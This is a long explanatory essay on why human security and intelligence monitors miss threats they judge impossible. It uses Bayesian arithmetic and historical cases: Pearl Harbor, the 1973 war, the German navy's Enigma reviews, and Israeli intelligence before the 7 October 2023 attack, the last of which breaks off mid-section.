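# Why monitors miss capabilities they do not believe are possible

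## How a small prior keeps scattered evidence apart

A monitor is a person, team or program that watches records or behaviour for signs of a threat. Intelligence services, police forces, banks and technology companies all use monitors. Most of the signs are ambiguous, and a monitor interprets each one according to what it already believes is possible. If one hidden actor leaves many weak signs, a monitor that does not believe such an actor could exist will find an ordinary explanation for each sign, and nobody will connect them.

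A hypothetical company has ten offices, with one security analyst in each. Over a month, the same intruder causes one odd entry in each office's computer logs. Somebody logs in at three in the morning in Leeds, a server restarts for no recorded reason in Lyon, and a former contractor's account comes back into use in Porto. A night shift, a failing power supply and a new contract would explain these entries, so the analysts write that down and move on. The company's engineers have always believed that nobody could get that far into the network, so none of the analysts is looking for an intruder or asks what the other nine have found.

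### Pearl Harbor and the unfamiliar

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which examines why the Japanese attack surprised a US government that had a great deal of intelligence about Japan. In a later paper comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, Wohlstetter defined a signal as a clue that points to an adversary's action or intention, and noise as the background of irrelevant or inconsistent signs that point elsewhere. Noise makes signals hard to detect, especially for someone looking for the wrong one. After the event, people forget the noise, so the clues to a missed threat look obvious, as the ten log entries do to anyone reconstructing the company's month.

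The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the book's foreword, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes at length. In Schelling's account, officials in Washington expected war and had thought hard about where Japan would strike, but they had settled on the wrong places. He blamed "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency that planners have never considered looks strange to them, so they assume it is improbable and see no need to consider it. It therefore stays unconsidered however long they plan.

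Schelling's remark concerns psychology, but the arithmetic behind it shows how much damage a low starting probability can do even when every analyst reasons well.

### Ten signs, one at a time and together

Bayes' rule tells a monitor how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It needs three quantities:

- The *prior* is the probability that the monitor gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence at hand.
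- The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is.
- The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after counting the evidence.

The rule is simplest in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 are the same thing as a probability of one in five.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how CIA analysts tried out the rule. Suppose foreign troops deploy to a border, and an analyst thinks the deployment is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of war double. In the trials, the analysts judged only the ratio for each new item of evidence. A computer multiplied the prior odds by that ratio and stored the result as the prior odds for the next item.

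Suppose that before anyone reads a log, the odds that an intruder is at work across the company's offices are 1 to 10,000. Each unusual log entry is three times as probable if there is an intruder as if there isn't. One entry moves the odds to 3 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.03%. The analyst in Leeds has good reason to attribute the login to a night shift, since the odds against an intruder are still more than 3,000 to 1.

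Ten entries together multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. The posterior odds are then 59,049 to 10,000, or nearly 6 to 1 in favour of the intruder, which is a probability of about 86%.

The individual entries are the same in both results. The difference comes from pooling, which means weighing many pieces of evidence together before deciding on any of them. Ten analysts who each hold one entry and dismiss it will never arrive at 86%. They would vote ten to nil against, and averaging their opinions gives 0.03%. Pooling requires collecting the ten likelihood ratios in one place, rather than the analysts' verdicts. A ticket closed with the explanation "night shift" doesn't record the entry's ratio of 3, so that evidence can't be pooled.

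A single analyst who sees all ten entries can make the same mistake by starting afresh with each one. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay by Davis, who for years taught a CIA course on intelligence successes and failures. In it, the supervisor of the agency's Arab-Israeli military analysts recalls how they missed the war of October 1973. The analysts were alert to the possibility of war but decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign, X. When X happened they waited for Y, and after Y they wanted to see Z. By the time Z arrived, the war had begun. X and Y should have reduced how much more evidence the analysts required, but evidently they did not.

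The result also depends heavily on the prior, which is easy to miss. Suppose one of the company's engineers puts the odds of an intruder at 1 to 10,000 and another puts them at 1 to 100 million. In ordinary speech both figures mean "not going to happen", and they still do after one odd entry. But if each entry triples the odds, then after ten entries the first engineer should put the probability of an intruder at 86% and the second at 0.06%. The first needs nine entries to pass even odds, and the second needs seventeen. A monitor that has never had to distinguish these two priors may not know which one it holds.

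Disbelief can also enter the calculation a second time, through the ratios. Zlotnick's example is the Cuban refugees who in 1962 reported seeing objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish had a reason to doubt the refugees and so gave their reports less weight, even though the low prior had already counted against the missiles. If disbelief likewise leads each of the company's analysts to shrink the ratio from 3 to 1.5, ten entries multiply the odds by only 58, and the posterior is about 0.6%.

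### When the hypothesis is missing from the list

If a prior is exactly zero, no amount of evidence can raise it, because zero times 59,049 is still zero. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, thought it unreasonable for anyone to be able to resist all possible evidence. He proposed adding a requirement to Bayesian reasoning that when a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should have probability zero. With any prior above zero, however small, enough data will make the truth almost certain. Lindley named the requirement Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The rule exempts matters of logic. For example, a long enough calculation can establish the millionth digit of pi, and the other nine candidates then have probability zero.

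Few monitors would explicitly give a hypothesis a probability of zero, but they can do so implicitly by leaving it off the list of hypotheses they consider. In one of Lindley's examples, a scientist treats a sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next toss an even chance of being a one. The calculation is correct, but the scientist's model contains no biased coins, which amounts to giving every biased coin a probability of zero.

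Another of Lindley's examples is closer to a monitor's position. A scientist who expects random digits sees a sequence that strictly alternates between zero and one. This would be very unlikely by chance, and an alternative comes to mind at once, so the scientist investigates it. Now suppose that the ones fall exactly on the prime-numbered places. This is just as unlikely by chance, but the scientist can think of no process with a reasonable probability of producing it, and can only record that something odd has happened. Lindley argues that every set of observations is unusual in some respect, and that having a reasonable alternative is what makes people act. The company's analysts are in the same position if "intruder" is not on their list. They may well agree that the month was strange, but they have no reasonable alternative to investigate.

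One defence is to include a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something not on the monitor's list, which keeps the total probability of the listed explanations below 100%. It is harder to decide how much probability to give the catch-all, or how to choose a prior for something that has never happened, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine either.

### Error and deceit come first

So far the company has had two hypotheses, an intruder or ten unrelated accidents. Real monitors nearly always have another explanation for the same evidence, such as error, chance, a spy or a misconfiguration. Suppose all ten offices use one logging system, which may have a fault that garbles times and account names. Such faults are much more common than master intruders, so we can assign this hypothesis prior odds of 1 to 100 relative to unrelated accidents. It explains the entries less well than an intruder would,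 so we can assign it a likelihood ratio of 2 per entry.

Bayes' rule handles this without any change. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide to the odds form, explains how to list the relative odds of several hypotheses and multiply each by its own likelihood. After ten entries, the relative odds are 10.24 for the fault (1,024 ÷ 100), 5.90 for the intruder, as before, and 1 for unrelated accidents. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 60% for the fault, 34% for the intruder and 6% for unrelated accidents.

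| Odd entries | Intruder, if nobody considers a fault | Intruder | Shared fault | Unrelated accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2% | 98% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| 7 | 18% | 9% | 51% | 40% |
| 10 | 86% | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| 12 | 98% | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 81% | 19% | under 0.1% |

The middle rows matter most in practice. As odd entries pile up, the company should first believe that its logging system is broken. An intruder becomes the more likely explanation only at the twelfth entry. A team that is halfway through this process and reasoning correctly will therefore be repairing the logging system.

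*Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012 online edition), explains why this happens, using a case from research on extrasensory perception. Soal and Bateman had reported in 1954 that Mrs Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. Chance would give one in five, or 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was nearly 26 standard deviations above that. Someone who compares only chance and telepathy, and does not start with an extremely small prior for telepathy, will then give telepathy a probability that begins with more than a hundred nines.

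Jaynes was unmoved, and held that Bayes' rule supported him. Someone might have kept the records badly, Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the whole thing. Jaynes grouped all of these under "deception", whether accidental or deliberate. Each could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could, and he thought each more probable than telepathy to begin with. The data therefore all but rule out chance, and nearly all of its probability shifts to deception. A higher score would only have strengthened the case for deception. Jaynes cites later evidence that supported his suspicion of the Soal experiments.

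In the company, the equivalent is a fault that produces odd entries as readily as an intruder does, so its ratio is 3 instead of 2. The fault then stays 100 times as probable as the intruder, and the intruder's probability never exceeds 1%, however many entries come in.

People who reason this way are sometimes wrong. Jaynes gives the example of meteorites. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed stones from the sky as folklore, and they changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, found a method that improved the resolution of certain signal measurements by orders of magnitude. At first nobody believed them, though Jaynes thought people would have accepted a claim of 50% at once. They won people over by giving away the software, so that doubters could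 run it on data of their own choosing.

Removing the rival explanation worked, and it would work for the company too. Suppose that after ten entries an engineer tests the logging system with a method that would miss a fault only one time in twenty, and finds nothing wrong. A fault becomes much less likely, and the probability of an intruder rises from 34% to about 80%. It would take roughly five more odd entries to raise it that much.

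### Where the multiplication fails

Likelihood ratios multiply only if the signs are independent given each hypothesis. If the analysts already knew whether there was an intruder, seeing one entry must not help them predict the next. If the ten entries are copies of three original events, the evidence multiplies the odds by 27, and the posterior is under 0.3%. Lindley observed that people often assume independence without noticing, as when a scientist ignores a colleague's paper while interpreting his own results. The ten analysts did something similar when each judged one entry as though the other nine were irrelevant to it.

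A shared fault breaks independence in a way that is particularly hard to spot, because the signs keep agreeing. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay gives the right answer 70% of the time, but 1% of pots come from workshops whose methods make the test read "British" 90% of the time, wherever the pot is from. The probability of a British origin peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row. It then falls, because a longer unbroken run makes it more likely that the pot came from one of those workshops. By the paper's figures, it is about 62% after twenty.

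They found the same pattern in police identity parades. If one parade in a hundred is biased against the suspect, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. So the 59,049 in the company's calculation is an upper limit, reached only if the analysts can rule out a common cause other than the intruder.

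Pooling also has to include the evidence against an intruder. Suppose the offices have five other records that are three times as probable without an intruder as with one. They cancel five of the ten odd entries and leave the probability of an intruder at about 2%. Wohlstetter's noise has the same effect. An investigator who gathers only the suspicious entries will conclude that almost any sufficiently large company has an intruder.

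Disbelief is often correct. Zlotnick pointed out that next week usually looks much like this week, so the hypothesis that nothing will change usually turns out true. Davis writes that mind-set, the CIA's term for an expert's settled model of how a country or an issue works, gives satisfactory judgments most of the time, and that more than one observer has called it "indispensable". The mind-set that usually makes experts quick and reliable also makes them slow to accept a real break with the past.

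A monitor that simply becomes more open-minded will make more false links, where it infers a single actor from events that have separate or innocent causes. Suppose the company, wanting to be careful, sets its prior odds of an intruder at 1 to 100 when the right figure is 1 to 10,000. After five coincidences, it will put the chance of an intruder at 71%, when the correct figure is about 2%.

A monitor's best response to a low posterior depends on the stakes. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, replayed the last ten days before Pearl Harbor with Bayes' rule, using probabilities based loosely on what American officers wrote at the time. After talks with Japan broke down and reports came in of two Japanese task forces forming, the chance that Japan's carriers were bound for Oahu, Pearl Harbor's island, rose only from 6.2% to 9.5%, while the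 chance for Manila Bay rose from 55% to 86%. Even on 6 December, the chance of a raid on Oahu within the next week was 2.5% in the model. An Oahu alert was nevertheless justified in the model on 2 December, because Blum and Paté-Cornell had set the loss from an unexpected strike at 100,000 times the loss from an alert. They found no record of how the commanders weighed those losses, so they relied on their own sense of history, and the date of the alert is sensitive to the ratio they chose. Still, a prior of 6% is far from zero. On these figures, a planner could have rightly thought an attack on Hawaii unlikely and still had good reason to put the fleet to sea.

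### Cannot, would not, would have noticed

"Nobody believed it possible" can mean that a monitor believed the thing could not be done, that this actor would not do it, or that the monitor would have noticed. Different evidence would overturn each of these beliefs.

Americans in 1941 held versions of all three. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, an essay for intelligence officers, reconstructed the popular view of Japan as a confused mix of the first two: the Japanese lacked the means to do serious harm and knew it, and in any case they were too cultivated to try. The belief that they lacked the means rested on stories that Japanese pilots had poor eyesight and that Japanese industry could only make bad copies of Western designs. There was good evidence against this belief, because foreign military observers in China had watched the Japanese army and its aircraft in action and were impressed.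 Northridge thought that their reports, which presumably reached the right offices, did little to change the stereotype.

In 1973, the belief that Egypt would not attack depended on a belief about what Egypt could do. As Davis tells it, CIA analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilise and read the movements as exercises or defensive precautions. They reasoned that shrewd rulers do not start wars they will lose badly, and that Egypt could not win until it had rebuilt its air force, which would take years. They were right that the air force was not ready but wrong to rule out an attack for that reason, because President Sadat planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles instead.

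The prior depends on both whether anyone could break in and whether they would bother. The company's odds of 1 to 10,000 might come from a 1 in 100 chance that anyone has the skill to get in, times a 1 in 100 chance that someone with the skill would bother. If an outside tester then breaks in, the first figure rises to nearly 1. The second stays the same, because the test doesn't show whether anyone would bother, so the prior rises to about 1 in 100. Five odd entries are now enough to make a break-in more likely than not, where before it took nine.

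"We would have noticed" treats an absence of evidence as evidence, so its force depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the absence is if the threat is real and if it is not. American listening stations last picked up radio signals attributed to the Japanese carriers on 26 November 1941, when the carriers seemed to be near their home ports. The stations then heard nothing more from them, analysts reported no sign of movement, and on 1 December naval intelligence concluded that the carriers were still in home waters. Yet Blum and Paté-Cornell, drawing on American reports from 1941, put the probability of silence at 0.8 whether the fleet was in home waters or in the open Pacific. If so, the silence gave no reason to prefer one over the other. The army and navy air commanders in Hawaii had warned in a March 1941 study that a fast raiding force might arrive with no prior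 warning from intelligence.

This belief can undo the benefit of pooling the evidence. Suppose someone at the company collects all ten entries and reaches 86%, but believes the alarms would have caught a real intruder 95 times in 100. Because the alarms have stayed quiet, that person adds a further piece of evidence with a ratio of one twentieth, which lowers the probability to 23%. If the alarms would really have caught such an intruder only 20 times in 100, the probability should have been about 83%. Nobody at the company can know which figure is correct without testing the alarms against that kind of intruder, and a company that thinks such intruders are impossible has little reason to run the test.

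## German reviews of the Enigma cipher, 1941 to 1945

From the summer of 1941, British codebreakers read much of the German navy's secret radio traffic, with some long gaps. The navy suspected this several times and held a review each time, but until late 1944 every review cleared the cipher. The reviewers considered codebreaking, sometimes at length, and then found another explanation for the loss they were investigating.

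Enigma was a portable cipher machine with a keyboard. Each key press sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs, and then through a set of wheels that turned as the operator typed. A receiver with the same machine and settings could recover the message. According to an Allied study quoted in *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014), a blog post on wartime codebreaking, there were 336 ways to choose and order the wheels and about 140 million million ways to connect the plugboard. Someone trying a million combinations a second would need about 1,500 years to try them all. Codebreakers who could guess a stretch of the original text, called a crib, could use it to rule out huge numbers of settings at once instead of trying each one, and they could build machines to do this.

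Some German experts understood Enigma's weaknesses. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) quotes the army mathematician Otto Buggisch. After the war, Allied interrogators asked him about possible weaknesses in the army's Enigma, without telling him that anyone had broken it. He said that one wheel moved too regularly and the others too seldom, that the machine needed more wheels, and that operators should have been able to rewire its reflector, the part that sent the current back through the wheels. Weierud and Zabell conclude that the German military could not imagine a government spending as much on codebreaking as Britain and the United States did. On that account, the mistaken belief was more about how much effort an enemy would make than about mathematics.

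### The Polish precedent

Germany had evidence of an effort to break Enigma before the navy's main reviews began. Polish mathematicians had broken the army's Enigma in the 1930s. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, the Germans learned of this from Polish papers they captured in late 1939, which included deciphered German messages. Other papers showed that two mathematics students from Poznań had been drawing exceptionally large salaries.

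German cryptanalysts studied the machine again and found that enciphering each message's starting position twice, as operators were doing, could reveal the key in special cases. But exploiting this would have taken a special machine or a long run on Hollerith punched-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had done anything so laborious. In 1940 the Germans tightened the procedure, increased the number of plugboard pairs from six to ten and let the matter rest. The Polish officers they questioned then and later confirmed that the cipher had been broken but did not know how.

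Later in the war, an Allied prisoner in North Africa told the Germans that the British and Americans shared a very large "park" of Hollerith machines, probably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Such machines were one of the two things the experts had said an attack would need, but nobody followed up the prisoner's report. According to Meyer, the naval high command apparently never learned of the Polish affair, though he also records that naval representatives attended some of the interrogations in 1943.

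### 1941: captured papers and a clumsy ambush

The navy first worried about captured papers. In 1940, after the British sank the submarine U-13, Rear Admiral Erhard Maertens argued that the enemy could exploit the wreck only if four things had happened: the crew had failed to destroy or reset the machine, the water-soluble ink on the key lists had survived, the enemy had worked out how the current settings differed from the printed ones, and the Admiralty had read the messages in time to divert a convoy. He thought each unlikely and all four together impossible. His reasoning was fair for the wreck, but it did not make it any less likely that the British had broken the cipher in some other way.

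In May 1941 the Royal Navy sank the battleship *Bismarck*, and in the following weeks it caught most of the tankers and supply ships that Germany had stationed in the Atlantic to support her and other raiders. Kurt Fricke of the naval war staff investigated and argued that British ship movements gave no sign that the British were reading German messages. The navy made some changes to its cipher procedures.

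In August the British captured U-570, possibly with its papers intact. On 23 September another boat, U-111, radioed the position of a meeting, and four days later a British submarine attacked the boats at Tarrafal Bay in the Cape Verde Islands. Maertens, by now head of naval communications, reviewed both events. In his report of 18 October, he stated that the enemy could not be reading current messages, but conceded on the next page that an intact capture would let them do so until the key lists ran out in November. He could not believe that the British would have bungled such a favourable attack at Tarrafal if they had known about the meeting in advance. He attributed suspicious U-boat losses to direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several places. The review found no serious problem. Mulligan's *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security,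 October 1941* (1985) examines it in detail.

Maertens gave too much weight to the ambush's clumsiness. Forewarned attackers are perhaps somewhat less likely to bungle, but a submarine with no warning is much less likely to be at a remote anchorage at the right time. The British had read U-111's message. Within six weeks of the review, they also caught the *Atlantis* and the *Python*, both of which were supplying U-boats in the South Atlantic.

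On 1 February 1942 the U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel. According to Crypto Museum's *Enigma M4*, this shut Bletchley Park out of U-boat traffic for nine months, until the Allies captured new key sheets. The reviewers were right to worry about capture, because British codebreakers did depend on captured material to get into the naval cipher. But the reviewers wrongly assumed that the benefit would end when the captured lists expired.

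### 1943: an answer to every point

Weapons and Warfare, a military history site whose account follows David Kahn's book *Seizing the Enigma*, describes several signs in early 1943 that the Allies might know where German U-boats were. They troubled Karl Dönitz, the U-boat commander and by then head of the navy. For two and a half weeks in January, his boats found no convoys on the North Atlantic routes to Britain. In February they sighted a few, mostly from the ends of their patrol lines, as if the ships were steering around them. Destroyers came upon a U-boat refuelling an Italian submarine far from any base or convoy route. German naval codebreakers, who were reading an Allied convoy cipher, found that Allied estimates of U-boat positions were uncomfortably accurate.

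Dönitz asked Maertens to investigate again, and Maertens answered every point. The Allied estimates themselves listed direction finding as a source. Papers from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port and whether they turned north or south. British information about two groups of U-boats was vague, and he thought codebreaking would have made it exact. The Germans had also recovered a new radar from a British bomber shot down at Rotterdam. It worked on a wavelength of 9.7 centimetres, which the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect.

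Most of this was true. The weakest part was the argument from vagueness, because it depended on codebreakers reading messages promptly and completely. The Allies often read messages late. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a US Navy history, cites a rendezvous message from August 1943 that took them eight days to read.

Dönitz accepted that radar explained nearly everything, "with the exception of two or three doubtful cases". One that still bothered him was an Allied report of 27 April, which placed five U-boats in an area where none had used its radio for several days, so direction finding could not have located them. A few days later he dismissed Maertens, for reasons that went beyond ciphers, and promoted Maertens's chief of staff, Ludwig Stummel. Stummel had run his own inquiry in 1940, and he maintained that "repeated and thorough investigations" had shown Enigma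 to be unbreakable. By then the navy was treating its earlier reviews as evidence for the next one, although they had all relied on much the same assumptions.

The navy acted on the inquiry. It set up separate keys for different regions, so that one captured list would expose less traffic, and put a good deal of work into radar. Its standard warning receiver, the Metox, had worked well in late 1942, according to the U.S. Navy's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence*. But in the summer of 1943 the German navy came to fear that aircraft were homing in on the receiver's emissions. The U.S. Navy's *German Naval Communication Intelligence* reports that Stummel's service gained a new section for radar that August.

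The most direct warning of the war came in the same month, when the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, passed on a report from a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department that the Allies had been reading all orders to U-boats for several months. The naval cipher security department replied that continuous reading was out of the question, but that the Allies might have recovered cipher material from a sunken U-boat. It therefore ordered a new keyword, "Andromeda", which told operators how to alter the printed settings. An enemy with a stolen list would now have to try 208 combinations (8 wheel orders times 26 plugboard arrangements). The keyword gave almost no protection against an enemy who was working out the settings from the messages, because an altered key is no harder to solve than a printed one.

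### 1944: the Indian Ocean

In February 1944 the Allies sank the *Charlotte Schliemann*, a tanker refuelling U-boats in the Indian Ocean. On 12 March they sank its replacement, the *Brake*. The captain of U-532, who had dealt with both ships, reported that the refuelling meetings had presumably been "systematically compromised". That evening another U-boat arrived south of Cape Town to meet the cargo submarine U-IT-22 and found an oil slick.

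Within 48 hours the navy was sending out emergency settings built from the names and service numbers of particular crew members, so that only the captains attending a meeting could read its location. The high command then investigated the two tanker losses exhaustively. It examined its own transmissions in the area, the radiation from its receivers and the known quality of Allied radar, and apparently concluded that the Allies could have found the ships without reading German messages.

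### One loss at a time

In all these reviews, the reviewers went through the losses more or less one at a time and asked whether each could have had a cause other than a broken cipher. For a single loss at sea, there is nearly always another possible cause, such as a passing patrol aircraft, a captain who transmitted for too long, or a dockworker who talked. Reviewers could also explain each loss differently without having to consider how unlikely the explanations were when taken together.

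The case of U-843 shows how hard it was to rule out every explanation other than a broken cipher. In late March 1944 German codebreakers read an American estimate of the boat's position, and U-boat command asked its captain, Herwartz, when the enemy had seen him. He replied that he knew of no Allied sighting, and the American estimate was very accurate. But he had sent a radio message on 24 March, so direction finding could still explain the estimate. The Allies had in fact obtained it by reading that message.

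The navy could instead have asked how often Allied forces appeared at places named in an enciphered message, compared with similar places that nobody had mentioned by radio. The explanations on offer lead to different expectations:

| How the Allies find U-boats | More often at places named by radio? | Even if the boats stay silent? | Do new keys stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols with radar | No | Yes | No |
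| Direction finding | Only where boats have transmitted | No | No |
| Spies in the ports | No | Yes | No |
| Captured key lists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A traitor who supplies the keys | Yes | Yes | No |
| Codebreaking | Yes | Yes | For a while at most |

The comparison would not have distinguished codebreaking from betrayal by someone with access to the keys. To tell them apart, the navy needed keys that no traitor could pass on. The crew-name settings of 1944 nearly met that requirement.

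The Germans carried out half of this test. Meyer reports that in 1943 they examined their meetings at sea and noticed that, for about a week in early August, Allied forces had visited every one, a marked change from before. They tentatively considered that the cipher might be broken, but the naval command left the question unresolved and preferred to blame radar and treason.

American naval codebreakers feared that the Germans would do this calculation properly, so they did it themselves. Between September 1943 and March 1944, U-boats reported Allied forces at 21 of 48 major meetings. The Americans thought this pattern too irregular to convince the Germans that their cipher was broken, since the Germans were ready to believe that Allied patrols were everywhere except perhaps the southern Indian Ocean. Whether 21 is suspicious depends on how many meetings patrols alone would have disturbed.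 If the rate was one in ten, and the meetings were independent, the chance of 21 or more disturbances is about one in 670 million, but if it was four in ten, 21 is unremarkable. The German navy could have estimated this rate from meetings that captains had fixed before sailing, provided there were enough of them.

What the navy chose to count also mattered. According to Weapons and Warfare, two-thirds of convoys escaped detection in August and September 1942, when the Allies could not read the U-boat cipher, but fewer than half did in the first five months of 1943, when they often could. The number of U-boats on patrol had also changed, among other things. An analyst who compared only those two periods would have concluded that the cipher was safe.

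An American officer did make the right comparison, between German and Allied messages, to check the Allies' own cipher. In March 1943 Lieutenant McMahan, a naval codebreaker in Washington, saw a decrypted message in which Dönitz cancelled an order only hours old and sharply changed his boats' course. McMahan suspected that the Germans had read an Allied message diverting a convoy. With some difficulty, he persuaded the staff of the convoy routing office to show him their messages, and he found the one that had ordered the diversion.

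### Explanations supplied by the Allies

The Allies deliberately created some of the other causes. When they located U-boats or Rommel's supply ships through decrypts, they often sent an aircraft to sight them before attacking, which gave the Germans a good explanation for the attack. In the earlier arithmetic, the aircraft moved the likelihood ratio of each sinking close to 1, so even a long series of such sinkings would hardly raise the probability of codebreaking.

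A sighting could explain one sinking, but not why Allied aircraft so often searched the right patch of sea. A reviewer who counted successful and unsuccessful searches might have noticed that the pilots succeeded improbably often. To hide this pattern, the Allies would have had to fly many searches over empty water or let some known targets escape.

The Allies were also sometimes careless. Meyer says they did not always follow the rule at U-boat meetings, and the "uncovered" sinkings of the *Brake* and U-IT-22 set off the alarm of March 1944.

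### Were the reviews unreasonable?

The historian R. A. Ratcliff is the reviewers' harshest critic. *Search for Security* argues that the naval investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider rather obvious signs that Enigma was compromised, preferring to blame agents and, above all, superior Allied radar and location technology. *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (2003) adds that they neglected the practical mathematics of cipher machines. *Delusions of Intelligence* also points to flaws in Germany's organisation. Weierud and Zabell support this last point, counting six major German codebreaking organisations that mostly did not cooperate. They also report that the army would not let its cryptanalysts attack the army's own real traffic. When the cryptanalysts warned in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable, the reply was that Germany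 had won all its battles so far using those ciphers.

Meyer doubts that the Germans were as confident as they later claimed. After the war, senior cryptographers insisted that Enigma was unbreakable, but from 1943 the armed forces behaved as though the Allies were mounting a large, mechanised effort against it. They restricted what users could send by Enigma, moved important orders to cables and couriers, and divided the traffic among more and more keys. In 1944 the army's cryptanalysts called the navy's Enigma procedures "totally inadequate". On this interpretation, many Germans believed that the enemy was reading their messages, but thought it was using stolen or betrayed keys.

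The reviewers' reasoning also has a fair defence. Direction finding, centimetric radar and Resistance agents all did help the Allies. The British were slow too, even with better evidence. They learned from Enigma decrypts that the Germans were reading Naval Cypher No. 3, their main convoy cipher in the North Atlantic. Weapons and Warfare dates this to December 1942 and The Independent's *Revealed* to August, but either way the British kept the cipher in use until June 1943. A navy can evidently keep using a cipher for months even when it accepts that the cipher has been broken.

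This defence is strongest for 1941, when Maertens had to explain only one captured submarine and one clumsy ambush, and his report admitted that a capture could be serious. It is much weaker after August 1943, because by then various German offices held the Polish decrypts, the prisoner's account of the Hollerith machines, the report from Washington and the count of disturbed meetings. Disbelief also delayed an improvement that would have made Enigma much harder to attack. A wheel with adjustable notches was ready for production in February 1943, but the authorities put off a decision because they still considered the existing machine secure.

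In July 1944 the navy finally assigned a lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, to find out whether anyone could break its Enigma. He had never worked on the machine and had a staff of twelve, later reduced to two capable men. Within six months he had a method that needed a crib of only 25 letters. The naval codebreakers then accepted that a solution was possible in theory, but the changes that followed were too small or too late to matter.

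As a last precaution, Stummel had proposed giving each U-boat its own key, to limit the damage from a capture or a betrayal. By February 1945 these keys carried nearly all of U-boat command's operational traffic, and the British solved only three of them, each for a short time.

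## The Hamas attack plan that Israeli intelligence judged beyond Hamas's means

On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian militant group that governed Gaza, crossed into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 captive, according to Michigan Public (2025). Israeli intelligence officers had obtained a copy of Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack, discussed it and judged that Hamas could not carry it out. They had more direct evidence than the German navy's reviewers, who had to infer Allied codebreaking from its effects.

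The Israeli military began publishing summaries of its investigations in February 2025, and Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, followed in March. Retired generals have since reviewed parts of the military's investigations. The role of political leaders is less clear. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry three years after the attack.

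### Would not, could not

Israeli officials believed Hamas did not want a large war. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the military's findings, officials thought heavy losses in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021 had deterred it. They expected better living conditions in Gaza to weaken its motive further, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Hamas's behaviour seemed to confirm their belief. It negotiated for permits that let Gazans work in Israel, and it stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another militant group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023.

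Israeli intelligence also believed that Hamas could not mount a large raid. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Southern Command, the regional headquarters for the Gaza border, envisaged at most a surprise attack by several dozen people crossing at six to eight points. A billion-dollar border barrier, completed in 2021, added to the sense of safety. The general staff worried mainly about Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets, and most of the intelligence effort focused on them. The military also assumed that it would get early warning of any large attack, as it acknowledged in a summary reported in CBS News' *Israel's army underestimated Hamas' capabilities before Oct. 7 attack*.

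Officials later combined the beliefs about intention and capability, telling the New York Times that Israel had thought Hamas lacked the means to attack and would not dare to. Different evidence bears on each belief, but an error about one could reinforce the other. After the fighting of May 2021, Israel's leaders concluded that Hamas was deterred because it had learned how badly the Israeli military could hurt it. That conclusion rested partly on an overestimate of the damage. The military thought it had destroyed 100 km of tunnels, which it took to be a large share of the network, but intelligence gathered in the later war showed that the strikes had destroyed 25 km of about 500 km, or 5%.

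### A plan in several versions

Israel had earlier warnings of an attack like the one in the Hamas plan it code-named "Jericho Wall". *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*, a 2023 New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes a secret memorandum that the defence minister signed in September 2016. The memorandum, based on an earlier Hamas plan, predicted that the next confrontation would take place inside Israel, with hostage-taking and the occupation of at least one community. It put Hamas's force at 27,000, up 6,000 in two years. In 2018 Israeli intelligence found a conceptual version of "Jericho Wall" itself, which Shin Bet did not consider a realistic threat.

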